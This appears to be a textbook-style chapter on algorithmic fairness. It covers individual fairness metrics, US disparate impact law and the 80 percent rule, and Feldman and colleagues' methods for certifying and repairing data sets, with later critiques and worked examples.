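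Kim and colleagues need the metric only for a small random sample of pairs, which experts rate. The ratings may be noisy as long as they are right on average, and the metric can take any form, even one that no algorithm could learn from the data. The tradeoff is that their fairness condition, metric multifairness, applies only to averages over comparison sets, which are sets of pairs such as all pairs of one self-employed and one salaried applicant. For every comparison set in a chosen collection, the average difference in treatment may exceed the average distance by no more than a tolerance τ.

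The condition would protect people poorly if the collection contained only broad groups. If group A = 1 has better credit on average than group A = 0, the average distance between the groups is large, and a bank could treat unqualified members of A = 1 better than qualified members of A = 0 without violating the condition. Kim and colleagues therefore use a large collection of narrower, overlapping sets, for instance all those that a short decision tree can define. This is practical because the number of ratings needed grows with the logarithm of the number of sets, so squaring the number of sets only about doubles the number of ratings.

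Narrow sets restore some protection for individuals. If the pairs in a set are on average 0.01 apart and τ is 0.01, the average difference in treatment is at most 0.02, so at most a tenth of those pairs can differ by more than 0.2. A person still has no protection if none of the sets reflects their similarity to others. Kim and colleagues also proved that the number of ratings cannot be cut much further. With random ratings, any method needs the number of ratings to grow with the logarithm of the number of sets, or its predictions become nearly useless.

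### Learned metrics and the people behind them

Another approach is to learn a metric from data and then train a classifier with it. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes two methods for learning the metric, FACE and EXPLORE. A person judges who is comparable, for example by picking out groups of similar people in the training data. FACE finds the ways in which comparable people differ and builds a metric that excludes those differences. The quality of the metric depends on the quality of the examples. *FairExpand* (2025) addresses a related problem in network data, where similarity is known for only some pairs.

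Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2020) ask for even less. Their method trains a classifier to give the same result when a person's protected features change. Fleisher calls it promising but notes that it gives up the "awareness" in individual fairness. Under this method, a rule that takes race into account to correct for past disadvantage cannot count as fair.

All of these judgments come from people, who may be biased. Asking more people averages out random errors, but Fleisher points out that it does not remove a bias they share. Ilvento suggests asking arbiters whether a sensitive feature should affect their answer. If they say no, other arbiters judge the same case with that feature hidden or changed, and a different answer is a warning sign of bias. Ilvento leaves the choice of arbiters to philosophy and public policy.

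Recent studies put such questions to ordinary people, using tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) proposes an experiment to decide whether the metric should include race. Crowdworkers see pairs of defendants whom a candidate metric rates as very similar but whose risk scores are very different. If the metric is good, the workers should find the difference in scores unfair. If they accept the difference significantly more often when the metric includes race than when it leaves out all disputed features, the metric should ignore race.

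*Elicited Adaptation* (2026) used profiles from COMPAS, the criminal-justice data set described earlier. Ten annotators judged the similarity of 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. The profiles showed age, sex, the charge and criminal history but not race, although the heading told annotators which population they were judging. A majority vote decided whether a pair counted as similar, and ties counted as dissimilar. The researchers then modelled the chance of a "similar" verdict as falling from 99 percent at distance 0 to 50 percent at distance 1. Separately, respondents judged which gaps in risk score were acceptable for pairs already classed as similar. This separates two questions that d combines: how alike two people are and how differently a classifier may treat them. But ten people are a small panel for setting a standard that society is supposed to have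 agreed on.

### Does the metric do all the moral work?

Even careful, unbiased people can disagree about the right metric. Suppose a white university applicant has an SAT score of 1400, a Black applicant has 1250, and their applications are otherwise alike. A classifier gives the first an 80 percent chance of admission and the second a 55 percent chance, a difference of 0.25.

One metric divides the difference in SAT scores by 500, which puts the applicants 0.30 apart, and the classifier satisfies the Lipschitz condition. A second metric first adds 150 points to the Black applicant's score, because the test may be biased and Black students typically have less access to test preparation. The distance is then 0, and the same classifier violates the condition. Both metrics are defensible, and the condition provides no basis for choosing between them.

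Fleisher, who gives the SAT example, compares this adjustment with a much worse use of race. Suppose a university's system prefers white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. Someone could construct a metric under which this system also treats similar people similarly. We can reject that metric only if we have already judged that this is an unfair reason to count the applicants as different. Philosophers have long objected in the same way that the principle of treating like cases alike is empty until someone decides which cases are alike. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness cannot define fairness, since it takes judgments about fairness as an input.

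Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, shows that the choice of metric can make the condition empty. If the data contain enough detail to tell everyone apart, a metric can put any two people at distance 1. Every classifier then passes, because their chances never differ by more than 1. A metric that puts everyone at distance 0 allows only rules that treat everyone identically. Räz also considers defining similarity by the recorded outcome Y, so that people with the same chance of a positive outcome must receive the same treatment. But when the features are detailed, few people have exactly the same chance, so this requirement may rule out very little.

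Defenders can reply that the metric is meant to contain the moral judgment. A lender or university has to decide which differences matter even without a metric, and Dwork and colleagues want that decision to be public so that others can challenge it. In the SAT example, critics can argue whether 150 points is the right adjustment. Ilvento adds that people are more likely to settle a dispute about a specific pair than one about hypothetical cases or group statistics, and regards disagreement between arbiters as "a feature, not a bug".

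This is a good defence of individual fairness as a tool, though not as a definition. Fleisher accepts that a metric could usefully collect people's judgments and that the Lipschitz condition could then reveal violations. Räz also sees merit in making the choices explicit, but asks why they must be expressed as distances. The defence works best for a metric with stated reasons, like the 150 points. It is weaker for one learned from thousands of comparisons, because the arbiters never had to give reasons that critics could examine.

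Fleisher also argues that for some tasks no accurate metric exists. Bridget and Claire apply to a university with the same grades and SAT scores of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, Claire has won science competitions, and the admissions committee cannot choose between them. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320, but the committee still cannot choose. If the committee's indecision means that the two are equally far from an ideal applicant, Claire's distance must be the same before and after the retest, because Bridget's has not changed. But the higher score has brought Claire closer to the ideal, so no metric can be consistent with all of these judgments.

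The argument depends on treating indecision as exact equality. If the committee could answer "too close to call", as in Ilvento's less strict version, a metric could place Bridget between Claire's old and new positions. That placement would be more precise than the committee's own judgment, and the metric's designer would still have to decide how many SAT points a year of volunteering is worth.

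## Disparate impact: the 80 percent rule and a test on the data

The Lipschitz condition needs a similarity metric, and even careful people disagree about what the metric should contain. Feldman and colleagues avoided that problem by starting from disparate impact, a US legal doctrine that compares groups and already had a rough numerical test. They turned that test into a check that an outsider can run on a data set without seeing the classifier.

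### Griggs v. Duke Power

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Duke Power, an electricity company, screened workers with a high school diploma requirement and a general intelligence test. Both excluded Black applicants more often than white ones, and neither had much to do with how well people did the job. Although the lower courts found no intent to discriminate, the Supreme Court ruled against the company in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), holding that good intentions do not excuse requirements that act as "built-in headwinds" against one group.

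The finding about intent was doubtful. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that argues for narrowing the doctrine, concedes a serious risk of intentional discrimination. Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a written test on the day Title VII took effect.

Lawyers distinguish disparate impact from disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. An employer who marks down applicants for being Black commits disparate treatment. If the employer instead uses a classifier that is not given race but favours applicants from postcodes where few Black people live, the result may be disparate impact. The disparate impact doctrine therefore covers redundant encoding, which fairness through unawareness does not address.

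Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A case that gets as far as trial has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

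A disparate impact is therefore not illegal in itself. A haulage company that requires a truck driver's licence may turn away more women than men, but it can easily justify the requirement. An imbalance in the workforce is also not enough to establish a disparate impact, the first step in a claim. In Wards Cove v. Atonio (1989), most workers on an Alaskan salmon cannery's production line were nonwhite and most of its other workers were white. The Supreme Court refused to infer a disparate impact from those figures alone, because many employers could otherwise protect themselves from such claims only by adopting racial quotas.

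### The 80 percent rule

Title VII does not specify how large a difference counts as a disparate impact. In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under these guidelines, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four fifths of the rate for the most successful group. With two groups, the disparate impact ratio is

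Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) / Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

and a ratio below 0.8 fails the rule.

Enforcement agencies use the 80 percent rule as a rule of thumb, but it does not bind courts. Feldman and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has resisted a "rigid mathematical formula" for disparate impact. They still adopt the 0.8 cutoff as a definition and acknowledge that it ignores statistical significance.

That omission matters for both small and large employers. Suppose an employer has ten applicants from each group and hires four from group A = 1 and three from group A = 0. The ratio is 0.75, which fails, but one more hire from group A = 0 would make the rates equal. Now suppose another employer has 10,000 applicants from each group and hires 4,000 from group A = 1 and 3,300 from group A = 0. The ratio is 0.825, which passes, although chance would almost never produce so large a difference.

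The ratio also depends on whether one compares hiring rates or rejection rates. If an employer hires 98 percent of one group and 90 percent of the other, the ratio of hiring rates is 0.92, which satisfies the rule. But the employer rejects 2 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, so members of the second group are five times as likely to be rejected.

An employer that fails the rule can defend its selection procedure with a validation study, such as one showing that test scores predict job performance. This can be demanding. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 items of documentation that the guidelines call essential for a study of that kind.

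### Predicting group membership from the features

Feldman and colleagues imagine an employer, Alice, who says that her algorithm uses only the features X and not the protected attribute A. An auditor, Bob, has to check whether the algorithm could cause a disparate impact. He has the data, but Alice will not show him the algorithm, so he tries to predict each person's group from X. If he cannot, no algorithm that uses only X could select the two groups at different rates.

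To make this precise, Bob needs a measure of how well he can predict A. Ordinary accuracy is a poor choice, because if 90 percent of applicants belong to group A = 1, he can be right 90 percent of the time by guessing A = 1 for everyone. The balanced error rate gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size. If f(X) is Bob's guess,

BER = ½ [Pr(f(X) = 0 | A = 1) + Pr(f(X) = 1 | A = 0)]

A perfect predictor scores 0. Guessing A = 1 for everyone scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss, because it gets everyone in group A = 1 right and everyone in group A = 0 wrong.

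The link to disparate impact is that any hiring decision can serve as a guess about group membership. Suppose a classifier selects a share β of group A = 0 and a share s of group A = 1. Bob guesses that everyone it selects belongs to group A = 1 and everyone it rejects belongs to group A = 0. He is wrong about the members of A = 1 whom it rejects, a share 1 − s, and the members of A = 0 whom it selects, a share β. His balanced error rate is therefore

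BER = (1 − s + β)/2 = ½ − (s − β)/2

If the classifier fails the 80 percent rule, β is less than 0.8s, so s is more than 1.25β and the gap s − β is more than β/4. Substituting this into the formula gives

BER < ½ − β/8

Any classifier that fails the rule therefore yields a predictor of A with a balanced error rate below ½ − β/8. If no predictor based on X has an error rate that low, no classifier based on X with selection rate β can fail the rule.

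The bank in the earlier example approved 50 percent of group A = 0 and 80 percent of group A = 1. Its decisions predict group membership with a balanced error rate of (0.20 + 0.50)/2 = 0.35. This is below the threshold of 0.4375 for β = 0.50, so the bank's data fail the test. The result is consistent with the 80 percent rule, which the bank also fails because the ratio of its approval rates is 0.625.

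The argument also works in reverse. If Bob finds a predictor with a balanced error rate below the threshold for its own selection rate, someone could turn it into a hiring rule by selecting everyone it assigns to group A = 1, and that rule would fail the 80 percent test. This shows only that the data make a disparate impact possible, because Alice's own algorithm might use the same features and still select both groups at the same rate.

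### Certifying a data set

In practice, Bob trains a predictor of A on the features, weighting errors in the two groups equally, and measures its balanced error rate ε. He then estimates β from the data and certifies the data set as free of disparate impact if ε is above the threshold ½ − β/8. If he knows only a range for β, he uses the lowest value, which sets the highest threshold and makes the test harder to pass.

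The certificate is valid only if Bob has found the best possible predictor. Minimising the balanced error rate exactly is computationally intractable in general, so Feldman and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard classification method, on an easier approximation. A weak predictor can miss a pattern that Alice's algorithm finds, and Bob would then certify data he should have rejected. Feldman and colleagues see an advantage in relying on a predictor, because better learning algorithms make subtle discrimination easier to detect as well as easier to commit, but Bob benefits only if his algorithm is at least as good as Alice's.

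Feldman and colleagues tested the procedure on three data sets. The Ricci data cover 118 firefighters who took a promotion exam later at issue in the Supreme Court case Ricci v. DeStefano. They compared white test takers with Black and Hispanic ones, and treated everyone who scored at least 70 percent as promoted. In the German credit data the protected attribute was age, split at 25, and in the Adult data it was gender. If β is the share of group A = 0 with a positive recorded outcome, the base rates given earlier imply thresholds of about 0.43 for German credit and 0.49 for Adult.

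The researchers tested each data set in its original form and in versions with features altered to reveal less about A. For each version, they measured the error in predicting A from the features, then trained logistic regression, support vector machine and naive Bayes classifiers to predict the recorded outcome. If the certificate works, every classifier trained on a version with error above the threshold should have a ratio of at least 0.8.

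The results nearly matched this prediction. A few versions just above the threshold had ratios slightly below 0.8, which Feldman and colleagues attribute to error in the estimate of β. For some versions below the threshold, a classifier passed the 80 percent rule, but in each case another failed or nearly failed.

A result on the Adult data shows why the quality of the predictor matters. With naive Bayes, the balanced error rate for gender reached 0.5 on several altered versions, but the disparate impact ratio still varied between versions. A ratio other than 1 means that the classifier selected men and women at different rates. By the formula above, its income decisions therefore predicted gender better than chance, even though the predictor trained to find gender did not.

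The test was also fairly lenient. The Ricci data left only about 39 people for testing, so one or two promotions could move the ratio noticeably. All the classifiers were trained to predict the recorded outcome, with equal weight on positive and negative outcomes. This weighting tends to stop a classifier from selecting only a handful of people, which is when the certificate fails.

### The gap in the guarantee

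The derivation holds for each classifier if β is that classifier's own selection rate. The procedure instead takes one value of β from the data and uses it to certify every possible classifier, including those with much lower selection rates. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) shows that a high balanced error rate does not rule out disparate impact when the selection rate can vary.

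Suppose a data set contains 1,000 applicants from each group, and 40 percent of group A = 0 have a positive recorded outcome. The threshold is then 0.5 − 0.4/8 = 0.45. The two groups have identical features except that 20 people in group A = 0 and 100 people in group A = 1 once worked for a particular firm. The best way to predict group membership is to guess A = 1 for those who worked there and A = 0 for everyone else. This misclassifies 90 percent of group A = 1 and 2 percent of group A = 0, so the balanced error rate is 0.46. Bob certifies the data because this is above the threshold.

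An employer with few vacancies then decides to hire only people who worked for that firm. It hires 2 percent of group A = 0 and 10 percent of group A = 1, so its disparate impact ratio is 0.2. This is a quarter of the minimum under the 80 percent rule, even though the employer used only certified data.

This can happen because the balanced error rate limits the difference between two selection rates, while the 80 percent rule concerns their ratio. If the best balanced error rate is ε, no classifier can produce a gap larger than 1 − 2ε, which is 8 percentage points in this example. A gap of that size has little effect on the ratio when an employer hires 40 percent of a group, but a large effect when it hires 2 percent.

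| Selection rate in group A = 0 | Highest possible rate in group A = 1 | Lowest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The certificate in this example therefore covers only classifiers that select at least 32 percent of group A = 0 (in general, the minimum share is 4(1 − 2ε)). Many employers and universities accept a much smaller share of applicants, so the certificate is least reliable when only a few applicants can be accepted.

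Feldman and colleagues recognized part of the problem when they observed that the threshold approaches 0.5 as β falls, and that a company could make discrimination harder to detect by interviewing many members of the disadvantaged group without hiring them. They still claimed that a certified data set is safe for any classifier, even one trained to predict an outcome other than the one in the data.

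Menon and Williamson's analysis also gives a test that does not depend on β. It weights Bob's two kinds of error unequally, by 4/9 for members of group A = 1 and 5/9 for members of group A = 0. A classifier satisfies the 80 percent rule exactly when

(4/9)(1 − s) + (5/9)β ≥ 4/9

which simplifies to β ≥ 0.8s. The employer who hires 2 and 10 percent scores about 0.411, below the cutoff of 0.444, so this test catches it. Menon and Williamson checked the result on the German credit data, using models that predicted age group with varying accuracy. The weighted error was on the right side of the cutoff every time. That is reassuring about the calculation, but the algebra already guarantees it for any single classifier.

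Certifying a whole data set this way is much harder. A rule that selects nobody scores 4/9, so the data pass only if no predictor scores better than that rule. This requires every combination of feature values to be at least four fifths as common in group A = 0 as in group A = 1. Data with detailed features will rarely meet that condition, and Bob still has to find the best predictor to know whether the data pass.

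A low balanced error rate is more informative than a high one. Menon and Williamson show that a predictor with a balanced error rate of 0.4 or less, used as a selection rule, gives a ratio of at most 0.8 whatever its selection rate. Bob can therefore use the test to warn Alice that her data are risky, but he needs her classifier's decisions to find out whether it passes the 80 percent rule.

### US law in December 2026

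The federal government has turned against the doctrine since Feldman and colleagues published their paper. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to begin repealing some of them (Executive Order 14281). On 10 December 2025, the Justice Department repealed parts of its own regulations under Title VI, the section of the Civil Rights Act that covers organisations receiving federal money. It argued that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination and that Congress added disparate impact to Title VII in 1991 but never to Title VI. In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

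The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on 9 June 2026, at the request of the EEOC's chair. It concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results regardless of likely intent. It interprets Title VII as prohibiting only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Under this interpretation, an employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. The worker must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists.

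Under the opinion, aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements are presumed to be related to the job. Duke Power lost in 1971 over such requirements. Federal agencies would now start with a presumption in favour of an employer in its position, but courts can disagree because opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel do not bind them.

Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that in October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House, for review, a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines. News reports up to early December do not describe a final rescission. If the rescission goes ahead, the 80 percent rule will lose its official status at the agency that did most to establish it.

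Title VII has not changed and still contains the three steps that Congress added in 1991. Griggs remains a precedent, and workers can still sue on their own after filing a charge with the EEOC. Private suits matter because the agency takes few cases to court. Littler (2026), a law firm that represents employers, counted about 97 EEOC lawsuits on substantive issues in the year to 30 September 2026. Disparate-impact claims about age rest on a separate statute, which the Office of Legal Counsel did not address.

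State and local rules do not depend on the federal guidelines. California's employment regulations recognise disparate-impact claims and apply to automated hiring tools. From January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an audit with each group's impact ratio, but sets no minimum ratio.

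The Supreme Court may also soon affect the doctrine. On 19 October 2026, it agreed to hear Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education, which concerns admission to four selective public middle schools in Maryland. Pupils qualify for a lottery through their test scores, but those at more affluent schools, where Asian American pupils are concentrated, need higher scores. A parents' group argues that the county designed the policy to reduce the number of Asian American pupils. According to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026), the lower courts dismissed the claim because Asian American pupils still made up a larger share of those admitted than of those who applied.

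This is a constitutional claim of intentional discrimination, so the Court will not rule directly on Title VII. PRRAC (2026), a civil rights research organisation, says the only question before the justices is whether the parents must show that Asian American pupils suffered a disparate impact relative to their share of applicants. Here, comparing selection rates helps the defendant. The parents argue that a government could set a racial target, hit it, and avoid any inquiry into its motives. PRRAC notes that lower courts could still uphold the policy if the parents win, but worries that the justices will go further than the question requires. The case could also influence employment law, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

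### The case for and against the doctrine

The Griggs case is a strong argument for disparate-impact liability. An employer with a history of segregation adopted a neutral-looking test on the day that open discrimination became illegal, and the workers still could not persuade the lower courts that it intended to discriminate. If the law had required proof of intent, the company could have kept its test. The doctrine also removes barriers that nobody meant to create. A test that does not predict performance keeps capable people out of work whatever the employer's motives, and the employer loses little by dropping it.

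Critics reply that the doctrine encourages the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. Almost every hiring requirement affects some groups more than others, and an employer that fears a lawsuit can protect itself by adjusting its decisions until selection rates match, which means treating individual applicants differently because of their race. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the government may not pressure employers into doing what the Constitution forbids the government to do. It adds that disparities can have innocent causes outside an employer's control, and that validation studies are so costly and demanding that they discourage employers from trying new ways of hiring.

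Much of the dispute is about how hard it should be to prove business necessity, so both sides can accept the three steps that Congress wrote and still disagree about most cases. If any plausible reason is enough, the doctrine prohibits only arbitrary requirements and badly disguised discrimination. Employers then have little reason to adopt quotas, but many requirements remain that exclude capable people and are only loosely related to the job. A strict standard removes more of those requirements but gives employers more reason to watch the racial balance of their hiring.

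Intent is harder to judge with classifiers, because a learning algorithm can pick up a proxy for race that none of its developers noticed. A rule based on likely intent may never apply to such a case. But retraining a classifier many times and comparing the results is much easier than redesigning a written exam. If developers find an equally accurate version with less disparate impact and the employer refuses to use it, even the Office of Legal Counsel would treat the refusal as grounds for suspecting discrimination.

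## Removing disparate impact by changing the data

If Bob's test shows that Alice's data could produce a disparate impact, Alice can repair the data instead of abandoning them. Feldman and colleagues change the feature values until they no longer reveal anyone's group. They leave the recorded outcomes unchanged so that a classifier can still learn to predict them. They want any classifier trained on the repaired data to select both groups at the same rate.

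### Repairing one feature

The method repairs one numerical feature at a time, in three steps:

1. Rank each person within their own group. F_a(x) is the share of group a with a value of x or less.
2. At each rank, find the value that each group has there and take the median of those values. With two groups, this is the midpoint.
3. Give everyone at that rank the median value.

If M is the distribution made up of these medians, a person in group a with the value x receives

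x̄ = F_M⁻¹(F_a(x))

where F_M⁻¹(u) is the value at rank u in M.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented test scores. Women's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 550 and standard deviation 100, and men's have mean 400 and standard deviation 50, so men are the disadvantaged group. After repair, both groups have mean 475 and standard deviation 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both receive 625.

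The repair preserves the order of people within each group. Feldman and colleagues value this because an employer can go on choosing stronger applicants over weaker ones. But the repair can change the order of people from different groups. A woman with 600 is half a standard deviation above the women's mean and receives 512.5. The man with 500 was 100 points behind her and is now 112.5 points ahead. This change is an improvement only if the same rank in each group reflects the same ability.

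Using the median as the target changes the data least. For a single feature, the earthmover distance between two groups is the gap between their values at the same rank, averaged over all ranks. The total distance is therefore smallest when the target at each rank is the median of the groups' values, because the median has the smallest sum of gaps to them. If three groups have values of 500, 560 and 700 at some rank, moving them all to the median, 560, changes them by 200 points in total, while moving them to their mean changes them by about 227. With two groups, any target between them gives the same total, which is about 150 points in the test-score example. Choosing the midpoint moves each group by about 75 points on average.

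Real groups differ in size, so their members' ranks don't match exactly. Feldman and colleagues handled this in their experiments by splitting every group into as many equal buckets as the smallest group had members and using each bucket's median. If group A = 0 has 100 members and group A = 1 has 900, each of the larger group's buckets holds nine members, who all receive the same repaired value.

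### Repairing only part of the way

Full repair can make a classifier less accurate, so Feldman and colleagues also allow partial repair. A number λ sets the amount, from 0 for no change to 1 for full repair. Geometric repair moves each value that fraction of the way to its fully repaired value:

(1 − λ)x + λx̄

At λ = 0.5, the woman's 750 becomes 687.5 and the man's 500 becomes 562.5. The table also shows what happens if an employer hires everyone who scores above 500.

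| Repair | Woman with 750 | Man with 500 | Women hired | Men hired | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 750 | 500 | 69% | 2% | 0.03 |
| Half | 687.5 | 562.5 | 56% | 16% | 0.28 |
| Full | 625 | 625 | 37% | 37% | 1.00 |

Half repair still falls far short of the 80 percent rule. With this cutoff, λ would have to be just over 0.9.

Combinatorial repair moves people through a list of existing values, which avoids impossible values such as 2.5 dependants. Suppose that five groups have 400, 450, 500, 600 and 750 at some rank. The person with 750 is two places above the median, so half repair moves them one place, to 600. With two groups the list would have only two entries, so in the experiments Feldman and colleagues moved people through all the valid values of the feature. Unlike geometric repair, combinatorial repair can reverse the order of two people in the same group,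 because how far each person moves depends on the other groups' values at that person's rank.

In *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) pointed out a more serious flaw in geometric repair. The repair can bring two groups close together without making them any harder to tell apart. Suppose everyone in group A = 0 scores between 0 and 1, and everyone in group A = 1 scores between 21 and 22. After 90 percent repair, the groups lie between 9.45 and 10.45 and between 11.55 and 12.55. They are much closer, but a cutoff of 11 still separates them perfectly.

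Random repair, an alternative to geometric repair, replaces each person's value with the fully repaired one with probability λ. No predictor of group membership can then have a balanced error rate below λ/2, so 90 percent repair guarantees a rate of at least 0.45. On the Adult data, logistic regression reached a disparate impact ratio of 0.8 with 30 percent random repair or 55 percent geometric repair. Its error rate was slightly lower with random repair, at 20.7 percent against 21.4 percent. However, random repair can give two identical applicants different scores by chance.

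### What repair cost in the experiments

Feldman and colleagues applied each kind of partial repair, at ten levels, to the data sets from their certification tests (118 firefighters, 1,000 German credit records and 48,842 Adult records). The method needs ordered values, so they dropped features with unordered categories. They measured utility as one minus the balanced error rate in predicting the recorded outcome.

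All three original data sets failed the 80 percent rule, and repair raised each above the 0.8 threshold. On Adult, full repair lowered utility only from about 74 to 72 percent. On German credit, it lowered utility from about 72 to 50 percent, no better than guessing. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the recorded credit decisions are the cause. Lost information about age is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because repair preserves the order of people within each age group, and a classifier should still be able to use that order.

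The firefighter data contain no record of job performance, so Feldman and colleagues treated the results of the original 70 percent pass mark as correct. Utility in that experiment therefore measures how much the repair changed who passed, but not whether it led to better or worse promotions.

The two kinds of partial repair performed about equally well. Some partly repaired versions had ratios above 1, which Feldman and colleagues regard as unfair to the other group.

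*Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* also repaired the Adult data for race and sex together, by ranking people within four groups: white men, white women, nonwhite men and nonwhite women. The loss of utility was close to the larger of the losses from repairing for race or sex alone, rather than their sum. This probably depends on having enough people in every group. The fairness measure could also hide unfairness to one group, because it averaged three ratios, each comparing one group with white men. Ratios of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6 would average 0.83, which passes the 80 percent rule even though the group at 0.6 fails it.

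Finally, Feldman and colleagues compared repair with three earlier methods on the German credit and Adult datasets: a fair version of naive Bayes, logistic regression with a penalty for unfairness, and a method that learned a new representation of the data. At any given gap in selection rates, some repaired version was more accurate than the earlier methods. Repair explains only part of this advantage, because even on the unrepaired data, their equally weighted logistic regression was much fairer and more accurate than the one in the earlier work.

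### Features that reveal the group only in combination

Repairing each feature separately can leave group membership perfectly predictable from the combined features. Suppose a bank knows whether each applicant has a savings account and whether they have a credit card.

| | Both | Neither | Savings account only | Credit card only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A = 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Group A = 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

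Half of each group has a savings account and half has a credit card. Each feature has the same distribution in both groups, so the repair changes nothing. But the two features always agree in group A = 1 and always disagree in group A = 0, so together they identify everyone's group. A bank that approves only people who have both would accept half of group A = 1 and nobody from group A = 0. The guarantee of equal selection rates therefore holds for a classifier that uses one repaired feature, but not for one that combines several.

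Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, solve this by repairing the features in sequence. They repair the first feature within each group, then the second among people who share both a group and a repaired first value, and so on. In the bank example, the savings account stays as it is. Among people with a savings account, everyone in group A = 1 has a credit card and nobody in group A = 0 does. Once the savings account is known, the credit card reveals only the group, so the method replaces it with a coin toss.

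The original method can't repair a yes-or-no feature, because people in the same group with the same value have the same rank and so all get the same repaired value. Johndrow and Lum's second improvement is to break these ties at random, which is where the coin toss comes from. If 30 percent of group A = 0 and 60 percent of group A = 1 have some qualification, and the groups are equally large, the target for both is 45 percent. The method adds the qualification to the records of about 21 percent of those in group A = 0 who lack it and removes it from the records of 25 percent of those in group A = 1 who have it. To limit the effect of luck on individuals, they average each prediction over 50 repaired data sets.

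One simulation used 10,000 people with two features that were related differently in the two groups. A linear regression still gave one group many more very high predictions when the features were repaired separately, but the two groups' predictions were nearly identical when the repairs were chained.

Johndrow and Lum then applied the method to the COMPAS records to predict rearrest within two years without using information about race. The AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. Among people who were not rearrested, the share wrongly predicted to be rearrested fell from 24 to 18 percent for Black defendants and rose from 13 to 22 percent for white defendants. But the method needs a good statistical model for every link in the chain, and Johndrow and Lum advise against automating that work.

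del Barrio and colleagues avoid the chain by moving all the features at once. They pair members of the two groups so that the total squared distance between partners is as small as possible, then move both partners to a point between them. In the bank example, they could pair people who agree about the savings account. The first feature then survives, and the credit card takes the value 0.5 for everyone. If the groups differ in size, the method splits people into weighted copies so that the repaired groups match exactly. This target is called the Wasserstein barycenter, and for a single feature and two equally large groups it is the same midpoint that Feldman and colleagues use.

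They compared the methods on 2,500 people from the Adult data, using five numerical features. They trained the classifiers on unrepaired data and repaired only the test data.

| Test data | Logistic regression error | Its disparate impact ratio | Random forest error | Its disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 20.6% | 0.50 | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| Each feature repaired separately | 21.3% | 0.94 | 21.5% | 1.09 |
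| All features repaired together | 20.8% | 1.00 | 20.5% | 1.00 |

Joint repair did better than separate repair on every measure, but the margins of error on the ratios are about 0.1, so this test can't show that joint repair was fairer. Separate repair is flawed, but the flaw seems to do little harm in the Adult dataset.

Recent work mostly improves the methods for computing and applying the common target. Pairing shows a lender how to repair data only for the people in its sample, so *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) interpolates between their values. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) adds an option to repair recorded outcomes along with the features, whereas Feldman and colleagues deliberately left the outcomes unchanged. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow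 Matching* (2026) compared several algorithms and found that most made a logistic regression fairer. Those that work directly on the sample tended to reduce its accuracy, while those based on neural networks preserved it but left part of the gap between the groups.

The original repair is still available as the "Disparate Impact Remover" in AIF360, a widely used fairness toolkit. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, searched the toolkit's online documentation and could not find which notion of fairness the tool is meant to satisfy.

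### Is repair itself disparate treatment?

To repair a new applicant's score, an employer has to know the applicant's group. In the test-score example, a woman and a man who both score 500 receive repaired scores of 437.5 and 625, respectively, and sex is the only reason for the difference. If the cutoff is 500 on the repaired scale, the employer hires the man and rejects the woman. This is the same as using a cutoff of 583 for women and 417 for men on the original scale.

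US employment law forbids both versions. A provision that Congress added to Title VII in 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, *Unlawful employment practices*, 1995). Repairing a feature that is not a test score, such as years of experience, would still conflict with the general ban on treating applicants differently because of these traits.

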